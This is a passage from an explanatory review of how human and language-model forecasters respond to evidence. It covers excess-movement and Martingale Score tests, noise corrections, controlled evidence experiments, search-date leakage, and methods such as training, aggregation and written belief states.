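They then applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made on 291 questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The ratio was 1.20, and 64% of the volunteers moved more than they should have. Excess movement seemed to be a stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. Reporting errors probably don't explain the excess, since a forecaster whose true belief was 50% would have had to make a typical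 error of 13 points.

Moore and colleagues found that volunteers in this tournament were nearly calibrated. They could be so while moving 20% too much because calibration compares each forecast with the outcome, not with the forecasts in between. In the simulation, someone who remembered only the latest clue would say 75% or 25% after each one, depending on which way it pointed. That person would be perfectly calibrated but would swing back and forth without learning anything.

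Forecasters can move too much in total without revising too often. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts from the same project. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less skilled forecasters tended to restate their first judgment or make rare, large changes. Movement depends on the square of each revision, so one needless 20-point swing adds as much as 16 five-point swings. The frequent revisers also looked at more information, so their revisions may partly reflect how closely they followed the questions. Small steps that all go the same way aren't a sign of good updating. Someone who climbs from 30% to 60% in six equal steps on question after question would fail Nordhaus's test.

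Augenblick and Rabin also tested an algorithm from the baseball website Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from the results of past games in similar situations. Over 11,753 games its ratio was 0.93, so its probabilities moved slightly too little. This may be because the game had changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, an algorithm based on old games would still put their chance at 90%. They also tested prices on the betting exchange Betfair, which had a ratio of 1.05 over 286,257 sporting events, or 1.01 without the smallest trades. Errors can cancel out even when the average is close to 1, as with the early overreaction and late underreaction that Augenblick and colleagues found in market prices.

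The movement test needs fewer questions than Nordhaus's test to detect the common biases. In simulations with 100 questions, some forecasters gave new evidence only 85% of the correct weight. The movement test detected them 63% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of correlated revisions. But a revision that starts from exactly 50% adds nothing to the movement test's statistic, even if it is unjustified. The test also rarely detects someone who updates correctly from a mistaken first forecast.

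### Entrenchment during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, developed a test to measure belief entrenchment in language models. They fit the line

revision = c + M × prior + random error

across many questions, and the slope M is the Martingale Score:

M = Σ (revision − average revision)(prior − average prior) / Σ (prior − average prior)².

Suppose a model starts at 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions and ends at 15%, 50% and 85%. The revisions are −5, 0 and +5 points, so M is 300/1,800, or 0.17. M is positive when high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, and negative when forecasts tend to return towards the middle, as they do when a forecaster repeatedly overreacts. If every forecast rose by ten points, M would be zero, and the error would appear only in the constant c. News shifted the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's models in roughly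 this way, so a researcher who looked only at M could have missed most of the problem.

He et al. tested six models on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The models reasoned step by step without access to search, and after each step GPT-4o estimated the probability that their reasoning implied. The table shows the Martingale Score per step when the models were given no special instructions, told to consider that they might be wrong, or told to argue only for their existing view.

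| Model | No instructions | Consider being wrong | Argue for existing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

All 18 scores were positive, and 15 were statistically significant (the exceptions were 0.002, 0.007 and 0.013). The average was 0.037. If a slope of 0.037 applied for five steps in a row around a midpoint of 50%, forecasts of 20% and 80% would drift to about 14% and 86% without any new evidence. Entrenchment was stronger on questions of judgment, averaging 0.103 for opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and 0.086 for predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper.

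When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 of 18 were negative. These estimates were less precise, so even DeepSeek V3's score of −0.093, which was farther from zero than any in the table, was not significant.

Forecasts were less accurate in the setups whose scores were further from zero. Among step-by-step forecasts, even setups with scores near zero did only slightly better than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, and those with scores around 0.04 did slightly worse. The link remained when He and colleagues controlled for factors such as the model and the instructions, but they did not show it for the conference papers. They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. The comparison between setups suggests this, but something else, such as poor reasoning in general, could have caused both the entrenchment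 and the inaccuracy.

A positive score can also come from a first forecast that was too cautious. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, and a model that corrected this as it reasoned would become more accurate by moving predictably away from 50%. This probably doesn't explain most of the entrenchment He and colleagues found, because the Brier scores were poor. But a positive score alone can't show whether the problem was the reasoning or the first forecast.

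Some drift may also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while it could see its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, even though it received no new information. Starting the prompt with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Choosing between fixed answers is also simpler than arguing about a future event.

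### When new data arrive

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment. They asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best combination of ingredients or components. One task had 1,728 possible ways to run a chemical reaction. The model chose five to try, saw the results and chose five more, for ten rounds.

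Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the models' reasoning, the probability each model assigned to an option being in the best combination. They then calculated the excess movement and the Martingale Score. On all six datasets in this part of the study, the probabilities moved too much and the scores were negative, which indicates overreaction. The probabilities moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Probabilities inferred from the experiments the models chose showed the same pattern.

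The overreaction did not depend on how much the models knew about chemistry. It appeared in all three versions of the task: one used real chemical names, another replaced most of them with generic labels, and a third disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. If the models had been sticking to their chemical knowledge, they should have shown entrenchment in the version with real names.

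The most obvious difference between the studies is that Akke and colleagues' models kept receiving data, whereas the models in He and colleagues' forecasting study had only their own reasoning to go on. He and colleagues say they did not study responses to outside evidence. The same model might talk itself further into a view when it has nothing new to consider and also give too much weight to the first results it sees when data keeps arriving.

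A related explanation is that showing a model its earlier work may make it less likely to change its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 stuck to its first answer only when the prompt showed it. In He and colleagues' study, the model's earlier reasoning was always in view, while the prompts that Akke and colleagues describe listed the results of earlier experiments but apparently not the model's earlier reasoning. The two studies also used different models, tasks and ways of handling measurement error. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to test the same models on the same questions with and without new evidence, and with their earlier reasoning shown and hidden.

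A model could overreact by these measures, revising a great deal after each round, and still make little use of the results. Akke and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu in which models did no worse on similar tasks when the researchers randomly shuffled the experimental results. Akke and colleagues suggest that models stay close to whatever examples are in the prompt. The models explored more widely when Akke's team removed the list of past experiments and let them learn from the data only through a statistical tool.

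A model's beliefs are also hard to infer from its discussion of what to test next. If the judge mistook a plan to test an ingredient for a belief that the ingredient was the best one, the first results would appear to shift the model's beliefs more than they did. The judge's estimates were only modestly predictive of which options were good.

### Random variation that looks like overreaction

A language model can give different forecasts when it answers the same question twice, as one of Lu and Zhang's did. A judge who reads a model's reasoning adds further error. Such noise makes a rational forecaster appear to overreact, because an answer that happens to be too high will probably be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues show that the measured Martingale Score is

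(true covariance of revision and prior − σ²) / (true variance of priors + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a model's true forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, and each stated forecast has random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the model is rational, the true covariance is zero, but the measured score will be about

−0.0025 / (0.0625 + 0.0025) = −0.038.

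This would hide entrenchment as strong as the average that He and colleagues found in forecasting. Excess movement also rises by 2σ² per revision, or 0.005 in this example.

Akke and colleagues correct the Martingale Score by using the forecast from one step earlier:

corrected M = covariance(revision, earlier forecast) / covariance(prior, earlier forecast).

Error in the prior creates the false slope because it affects both the prior and the revision, whereas error in the earlier forecast affects neither. In a test on a simulated rational forecaster with noisy answers, the correction changed the score from −0.035 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A similar correction reduced the simulated forecaster's excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. The overreaction reported for language models is what remained after these corrections.

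The corrections assume that errors in successive forecasts are unrelated. He and colleagues did not correct for noise, so their scores may understate entrenchment. But their judge rated all the steps of an argument at once. If it misread every step in the same way, its errors would have biased the scores less.

Noise makes both of the older tests more likely to show overreaction. An accidentally high forecast makes the current revision too large and the next one too small, so successive revisions appear to reverse. It also leaves the outcome below the forecast on average, which pushes the slope of errors on revisions below zero. Carelessness could therefore account for some of the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues found in individuals, and averaging many forecasts would remove most of this noise.

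Augenblick and Rabin point out that noise can come from the forecaster as well as from measurement. A person whose beliefs really do fluctuate at random is not a rational forecaster. The same applies to an AI system that gives its users a different probability each time they ask the same question. The remedy is to average several answers, not to tell the system to give less weight to news.

### Evidence the forecaster ignores

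A forecaster who never revises can pass the movement test and have a Martingale Score of zero. In the earlier example of leaks about a rate cut, someone who ignores the leaks and stays at 30% shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty until the decision arrives, when the forecast jumps to 0 or 100%. The expected squared jump is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is exactly the uncertainty that disappears. As Augenblick and Rabin explain, these forecasts are the same as those of a rational person who never heard about the leaks. The two older tests can't detect the problem either, because there are no revisions to compare.

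The neglect shows up only when a researcher compares the errors with what the forecaster could have known:

outcome − forecast = c + e × leak + random error,

where leak is 1 if one occurred and 0 if not. Cuts happen 60% of the time after a leak and 20% of the time otherwise, so a constant forecast of 30% is 30 points too low in the first case and 10 points too high in the second. The slope e is 0.40, and a forecaster who had used the leaks properly would have a slope of zero. This test requires a record of the leaks as well as the forecasts and outcomes. For ordinary news, a researcher would also have to decide which of the many available stories to include, and whether the forecaster could have seen them in time.

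## How can an AI forecaster's sensitivity to evidence be tested?

As the example of the leaks showed, a forecaster's revisions do not reveal that they ignored a piece of news. A researcher can get around this by controlling what the forecaster reads. Language models suit such experiments better than people, who cannot forget on demand the news they have read. A researcher can put the same question to a model hundreds of times in separate conversations, and it will not remember the earlier ones.

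### One question, six conditions

In a full test, the model forecasts the same question six times, and only the accompanying text changes. For example, the question might be whether the central bank will cut its interest rate, with a prior of 30%. A news agency reports that a senior official favours a cut. The agency has run such reports before 60% of past cuts and 20% of the meetings that left rates unchanged, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A gossip website has run such reports before 75% of cuts and 50% of the other meetings, so the same report there has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

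The table compares an ideal forecaster's answers in each condition with those of three forecasters that have different faults. The first ignores all text. The second treats any article on the topic as evidence that a cut is coming, with an extra likelihood ratio of 2. The third treats every report as independent and equally reliable.

| Text supplied | Ideal | Ignores text | Raised by any article | Treats all reports alike |
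|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Agency report favouring a cut | 56% | 30% | 72% | 56% |
| Placebo: history of the bank's building | 30% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| The agency report, five times | 56% | 30% | 72% | 99% |
| Agency report opposing a cut (ratio 1/3) | 13% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| The first report, on the gossip website | 39% | 30% | 56% | 56% |

A study that used only the first two rows would give the last forecaster a perfect score and conclude that the forecaster who goes to 72% gives too much weight to the official's views. The second conclusion is wrong, because going from 46% with the placebo to 72% with the report triples the odds, which is the correct change. That forecaster's whole error comes from reacting to the presence of an article.

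In Lu and Zhang's experiment with fabricated news, five articles pointing towards yes raised one model's forecasts by 21.5 points, while five pointing towards no lowered them by 9.7. After allowing for the 3.6-point rise that balanced articles caused, the effects were 17.9 and 13.3 points, so the model's responses to the two kinds of evidence were less uneven than the raw changes suggested.

The texts should be about the same length and appear in the same place in the prompt, with the same instructions. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which tests forecasting systems with fake news, tells every system that the evidence may be unreliable and that it should weigh it critically. An instruction like that may weaken a model's response to good evidence as well as bad, so it should appear in every condition or in none. The study also checks whether the model's written reasons express doubt that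 the fabricated event is real. This could help distinguish a model that expresses no doubt about a source from one that expresses doubt but changes its forecast anyway.

Five identical copies of a report are easy to recognise, but newspapers usually rewrite a story before running it. A harder version of the test would use five paraphrases and say that they all rely on the same agency report, and the right answer would still be 56%.

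### Separating updating from random variation

If a model forecasts 30% without the report and 36% with it, the report may have had no effect, because Lu and Zhang's repeat runs also differed by 6 points on average. Each of those forecasts was already the median of five samples, so resampling the last step isn't enough to measure this variation. The researcher has to rerun the whole system, including its searches and summaries.

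If the random errors are normally distributed, an average gap of 6 points implies that each run has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. The difference between two conditions, each averaged over n runs, then has a standard deviation of

5.3 × √(2/n) points.

That is 7.5 points with one run per condition, 3.4 with five and 1.7 with twenty. Five runs are enough to detect a move from 30% to 56% on a single question, but not one from 30% to 33%.

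Averaging the size of revisions over hundreds of questions does not remove these errors, because a six-point rise and a six-point fall both count as six points of movement. A model that ignored all news would therefore seem to revise its forecasts by six points per question. The researcher can run the no-information condition twice, measure the average size of the difference between the two runs, and count only movement beyond that as a response to the text.

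### What to compare the forecasts with

The likelihood ratios in the rate-cut example are invented. For real news, researchers have to judge a model's revisions by some other standard.

Researchers can measure an AI forecaster's updating precisely in an artificial task, where they can calculate how far each piece of evidence should move its probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests language models in invented worlds that each contain eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model has to work out which class it is dealing with as the results arrive. However, a good result may not carry over to forecasts about the news. In one version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro can write and run code, so it may simply calculate the correct probabilities, which is impossible for a story about a central banker.

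A compromise is to use a realistic question and state the source's record in the prompt, as in the example of the news agency, so that Bayes' rule gives an answer. This tests whether a model can use a likelihood ratio that someone has worked out for it, but not whether it can judge the strength of an ordinary article.

EvolveCast used another standard, the change in a crowd forecast. The crowd has usually seen more information than the model, and its average forecast can react slowly even when its members don't. A model can also match the crowd without understanding any news. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market forecasts in its prompt. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and were identical on 26 of 122 questions. Those market forecasts were typically ten days old, so they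 were not the best available.

Removing the price from the prompt does not always prevent this, because a model with a search tool may still find the price. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest giving every model the crowd forecast and measuring how much each one improves on it (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025).

The outcome is the only standard that does not depend on someone else's judgment, but it can be used only to test responses to real evidence. If a researcher invents a report that an official opposes an interest rate cut, the central bank's decision cannot show how much that report should have changed the model's forecast.

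The result of a test also depends on how the forecasts are scored. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, but has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). If the test measured only calibration, learning who the front-runners were would seem to have made the forecasts worse.

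Several of the six conditions can be tested without any of these standards. The placebo forecast should equal the forecast with no text, five copies should have the same effect as one, and the gossip website should move the forecast less than the agency does. The researcher can check these results on the day of the experiment by comparing the model's forecasts with each other. The researcher needs outcomes only to find out whether real evidence moved the forecast by the right amount.

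### Conditional forecasts

A researcher can also ask the model in advance how far a piece of evidence should move it. The model gives four probabilities in separate conversations: that the event A will happen, that the evidence E will appear, that A will happen if E appears, and that A will happen if it doesn't. A coherent forecaster's answers satisfy

P(A) = P(A given E) × P(E) + P(A given not E) × P(not E).

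The researcher then starts a new conversation, tells the model that E has appeared, and asks for P(A) again. The new forecast should equal the earlier P(A given E).

Suppose a model's four answers match the earlier rate-cut example, in which the chance of a cut is 30% now and 60% after a leak. If the model is then told of a leak and raises its forecast only to 40%, it has multiplied its odds by 1.56 instead of 3.5. On the log scale, that is about a third of the revision its own answers implied. The researcher can detect this underreaction without knowing how informative a leak really is.

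The evidence has to be the same in both steps. A news article that reports a leak will usually contain other facts, such as what the official said about inflation, and these may justify a different forecast. A plain sentence stating that the leak occurred is a fairer test. The model should also see that sentence right after the first step, because if it hears about a real leak three months later, it will have other news to consider.

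The test would be easier to pass if the forecaster were asked for the conditional forecasts together. The forecasting company FutureSearch's product forecasts both branches jointly because two separate runs can diverge, according to the company's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. This suits customers who want coherent numbers, but it hides the inconsistency that a researcher is looking for.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' answers fit the formula, but did not then reveal E. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed in 45% to 69% of cases, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Some of these failures probably came from random variation,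 since the model answered each question separately.

Passing the check is weak evidence of skill. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies the formula, and so does one that ignores E. Across the forecasters that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested, the correlation between inconsistency on this check and the Brier score ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. The correlations were higher, from 0.69 to 0.92, for a related check that tests whether the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first.

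These results are two years old, and there is little public evidence about newer models. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea of a condition. Researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters. The researchers plan to have a proper benchmark within months. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already asks leading models how the risk of catastrophe would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

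A model may answer a causal question when it was asked a conditional one. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A forecaster who learns that the party has won should expect a weaker economy, even if the party's policies would help. A model that estimates only the effect of the party's win will give the wrong conditional probability, and may then appear to overreact or underreact when the evidence arrives.

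The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out repeatedly to see how often each outcome follows. This gives them a known answer in a much richer setting than an urn, although forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game.

### How many questions are needed

Accuracy is a very insensitive measure of whether a forecaster uses evidence, because a justified 10-point change in a forecast improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01. If the forecast moves from 50% to 60%, the score improves by 0.09 when the event happens and worsens by 0.11 when it doesn't. The standard deviation of the gain is therefore about 0.1, ten times the expected gain.

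Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which is called 80% power. The number of questions this takes is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / expected gain)² = 7.84 × (0.1 / 0.01)²,

or about 780. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. Near even odds, the standard deviation is roughly as large as the move itself, which gives the following figures.

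| Justified move | Expected Brier gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,100 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 780 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 200 |

With 202 questions, Schneider and Schramm could therefore have reliably detected a benefit only if the added facts justified moving forecasts by about 20 points. Karkar and Chopra had only 150 questions, so the justified moves would have had to be even larger.

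The calculation assumes that the model answers the same questions with and without the evidence, and that the researcher compares the two scores question by question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes paired comparisons of this kind between models, on up to 3,000 questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved markets. The calculation also assumes that the forecasts contain no random error. If each run has a random error of 5.3 points, the number of questions needed rises from 780 to about 1,230. Averaging five runs per condition lowers it to about 870.

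Related outcomes can increase the number of questions needed much further. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. Clemen and Winkler's formula for overlapping sources gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 780 questions come in groups of ten, and the gains within a group correlate at 0.2, they provide about as much information as 780 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 280, independent questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result.

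Underreaction is hard to detect from accuracy alone, even in a large study. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 55% when the evidence justifies 60% still gets three-quarters of the possible improvement in expected Brier score (0.0075 out of 0.01). Distinguishing this forecaster from an ideal one by Brier score would take about 3,000 questions. When the justified forecast is known, measuring the movement directly takes far fewer questions. If the typical move is 5 points instead of 10, and moves vary between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 35 questions with five runs per condition are enough.

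### Keeping later information out

Waiting for hundreds of questions to resolve takes months, so researchers often test models on past events and restrict the models' searches to pages from before a chosen date. Later information can still reach the models, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe three ways this happens.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no. In one dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

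Search engines can also leak information about later events. Web pages change without changing their publication date, and an old article may have a sidebar with today's headlines. Even an unchanged page can hint at later events if they caused the search engine to rank it highly. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

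Finally, a model's training data may include information about events after its official knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o normally denied any knowledge of events after October 2023. When told in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that the risk is greater for larger models, since they memorise more.

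El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters fail. They used the filters to retrieve about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, and a language model rated how much each page revealed. Google returned at least one page containing major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one that gave away the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

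They then had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 of the questions, all of which had at least one page that gave the answer away.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with major leaks | 4.8 | 0.108 |

Giving the model more than 70 legitimate pages per question made almost no difference to its accuracy, although 93 questions are too few to rule out a useful gain. A researcher who had not checked for leaks would have concluded that search made the model far more accurate. The same model judged which pages were leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

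Leakage can also make a model look insensitive to evidence. If the model learned the outcome during training, its forecast without any news will already be close to 0 or 100%, so real evidence will hardly change it.

The safest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet. For past events, the next best option is to use a fixed archive of pages saved at the time. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a web crawler saved it, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029.

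### Replaying past events

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an archive of this kind, which lets researchers replay an event from its beginning. It contains 1,568 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million news articles. A model forecasts each event on several dates. On each date, it can run code and search for and read articles published up to that day. Researchers can later test any other model on the same questions and dates, with the same articles available.

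Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events, running each of 797 combinations of event and date four times. The models forecast without tools, with tools but no memory of earlier dates, and with tools and a notebook carried from one date to the next. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so its value for a yes-or-no question is twice what it would be on the usual scale. A forecaster who gave every option an equal chance would have averaged 0.771.

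Tools improved the scores of all 12 models, with GPT-5.5 going from 0.698 to 0.564. Between the first and last third of an event, the average score improved from 0.670 to 0.606 when models had tools but no notebook, and stayed near 0.769 when they had no tools. So the models did not improve just because the deadline was closer, a possibility Moore and colleagues could not exclude in their tournament.

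The improvement was also larger when there was more new evidence. Ye and colleagues estimated the amount of new evidence between two dates from what the other models had written in their notebooks. The score improved by an average of 0.007 in the quarter of intervals with the least new evidence and 0.071 in the quarter with the most. Models that recorded more new evidence also tended to improve more over an event (a rank correlation of 0.74). The number of searches they made was less strongly correlated with improvement (0.31).

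This is good evidence that current models learn something from the news, but the benefit may be smaller on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues kept only events for which the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast, and they favoured dates on which the market had moved or there was a lot of news. The market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438 over an event, about two and a half times the models' gain, although traders may have had information that was missing from the archive.

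The notebook reduced the cost of a forecast by a median of 24% for the five commercial models, but it improved the scores of only half of the 12 models. A drop in technical faults can also look like better use of evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 with the notebook, but its share of unusable answers also fell, from 4.5% to 0.5%, and Ye and colleagues had scored each unusable answer as an equal chance for every option. On questions where the model gave usable answers both with and without the notebook, the notebook made no real difference.

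Forecast-Dojo does not yet include placebo articles, repeated reports or changed sources. A fixed archive would make them easy to add, since a researcher could insert one article and rerun the forecast for the same date.

Recording a model's probability while it is still doing research can also help. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) did this for two models trained to forecast. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one model's Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first recorded forecast to 0.160 at the last, though not steadily. Confidence also rose, sometimes wrongly. One question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week. The model found that the price had peaked at $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%. It later read that only prices after the market's creation counted. Its final answer alone would not have shown that it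 had first misread the question.

### Stress tests of evidence sources

A model with several kinds of evidence also needs a way to choose which to rely on. Wang (2026) tested this choice with "behavioural stress tests" in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* The system tested uses simple rules to send each ForecastBench question to one of several methods, such as checking how often a data series rose over similar periods in the past, or combining five forecasts based on different evidence. The rules use features such as how much past data exists and whether a market price is available.

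The best method depended on the question. On 200 questions about armed conflict and unrest, past frequencies did better than the combined forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.154. On 70 questions from Polymarket, the combined forecasts did better, with 0.017 against 0.021. Choosing a method for each question gave an overall score of 0.1846 on 1,077 questions, slightly better than the 0.1876 from past frequencies alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from an improvement of 0.0062 to a loss of 0.0005, so the result does not establish that choosing helped.

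Rules that worked on one set of questions did not always work on the next. Over 16 later sets, the original rules averaged 0.1867, worse than past frequencies alone (0.1841). When Wang adjusted the rules after each set using only resolved questions, the average improved to 0.1839, which was clearly better than the original rules but only negligibly better than past frequencies.

All the methods in these tests were fixed calculations that imitate the structure of AI forecasting systems, and no language model read the news. The results suggest that a forecaster should weight the same kind of evidence differently on different questions, but the tests did not measure whether language models do so. A researcher could test this by giving a model a past frequency and a news report on each question, and varying one while holding the other fixed.

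## What helps forecasters make better use of information?

New information may not help forecasters much because they never find the useful facts, weigh them wrongly, or make random errors that cancel the benefit. Researchers have improved forecasts with training, teamwork, averaging, written notes and new ways of training language models. Most of these studies measured accuracy but not how much forecasters revised their forecasts when they received new evidence.

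### Training and teamwork

Moore and colleagues found that an hour of training made volunteers in the Good Judgment Project less overconfident, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used data from the same project to study where such gains came from. They divided forecasters' shortcomings into bias, lack of information, and noise. To illustrate, suppose someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster estimates the probability that both flips land heads. A forecaster who always says 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.188.

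- **Information:** A forecaster who sees the first flip says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The expected score improves to 0.125.
- **Noise:** A forecaster who sees an unrelated flip, mistakes it for the first one and makes the same revisions has an expected score of 0.25.
- **Bias:** A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time always says 36% and has an expected score of 0.200.

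Satopää and colleagues estimated all three for groups of volunteers, using forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. The last three columns show how much each change reduced the Brier score, as a share of the first group's score. These reductions are estimates from a statistical model, so they do not add up exactly to the difference in actual scores.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
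|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams, untrained and trained | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained, individuals and teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained, individuals and teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Reducing noise accounts for more than 80% of the benefit of training and about half the benefit of teamwork. The project designed the training to correct biases such as base-rate neglect, but it hardly changed bias. In this analysis, bias meant overestimating the chance that the status quo would change. Teamwork reduced all three problems. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would have cut the Brier score of untrained individuals by about half, while removing all bias would have cut it by a third.

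The last row suggests that the best forecasters stand out more for their consistency than for unusually perceptive readings of the news, as Satopää and colleagues conclude. It does not show that putting people in elite teams improves their forecasts, since the superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy.

However, the model counts overconfidence as noise, because random errors also make forecasts too extreme. Someone who consistently gave every news story too much weight would therefore look noisy, so training may have reduced that kind of overreaction as well as inconsistency. The analysis cannot separate the two because it compares forecasts with outcomes and does not examine revisions. The project's most accurate forecasters did make small, frequent revisions, but that finding describes a habit rather than the effect of a treatment.

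### Combining forecasts by formula

Combining forecasts with a formula can remove noise even if no forecaster changes their mind. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the same analysis to several ways of combining the project's forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex Bayesian formulas also reduced bias and made better use of information spread among forecasters.

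As the earlier example of two independent experts showed, averaging wastes knowledge that only some forecasters have. An average also tends to be too close to 50%, because an error can lower a 99% forecast a lot but raise it by at most one percentage point. One partial solution is to convert each probability to a point on the normal distribution, average the points and convert the result back. For forecasts of 60% and 99%, this gives 90%, while an ordinary average gives 79.5%. The result still lies between the two forecasts, so it cannot recover what each forecaster knew separately.

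The regularized Bayesian aggregator is designed to separate noise from private knowledge. Well-calibrated forecasters can disagree only so much, so extreme disagreement must contain some noise, and the formula estimates the minimum amount. It also requires the forecast that the forecasters would have made from their shared information alone. The project did not routinely collect this, so Satopää and colleagues used 50%, which is a poor starting point for questions on which the status quo changed only about a fifth of the time.

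### Writing down a belief state

Language models that search the web usually add every result to one growing prompt, which fills up with old and repeated material. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, by Kevin Murphy, describes a system that also keeps a short written belief state. This contains the current probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The system works as follows:

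1. The model receives the question, the forecast date and, if the question comes from a prediction market, the current price.
2. It writes a belief state and chooses an action, such as a web search.
3. The system carries out the action, filters out later information and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model updates the belief state and chooses another action or submits a forecast. It has at most ten steps.
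5. The system repeats the process five times and averages the forecasts.

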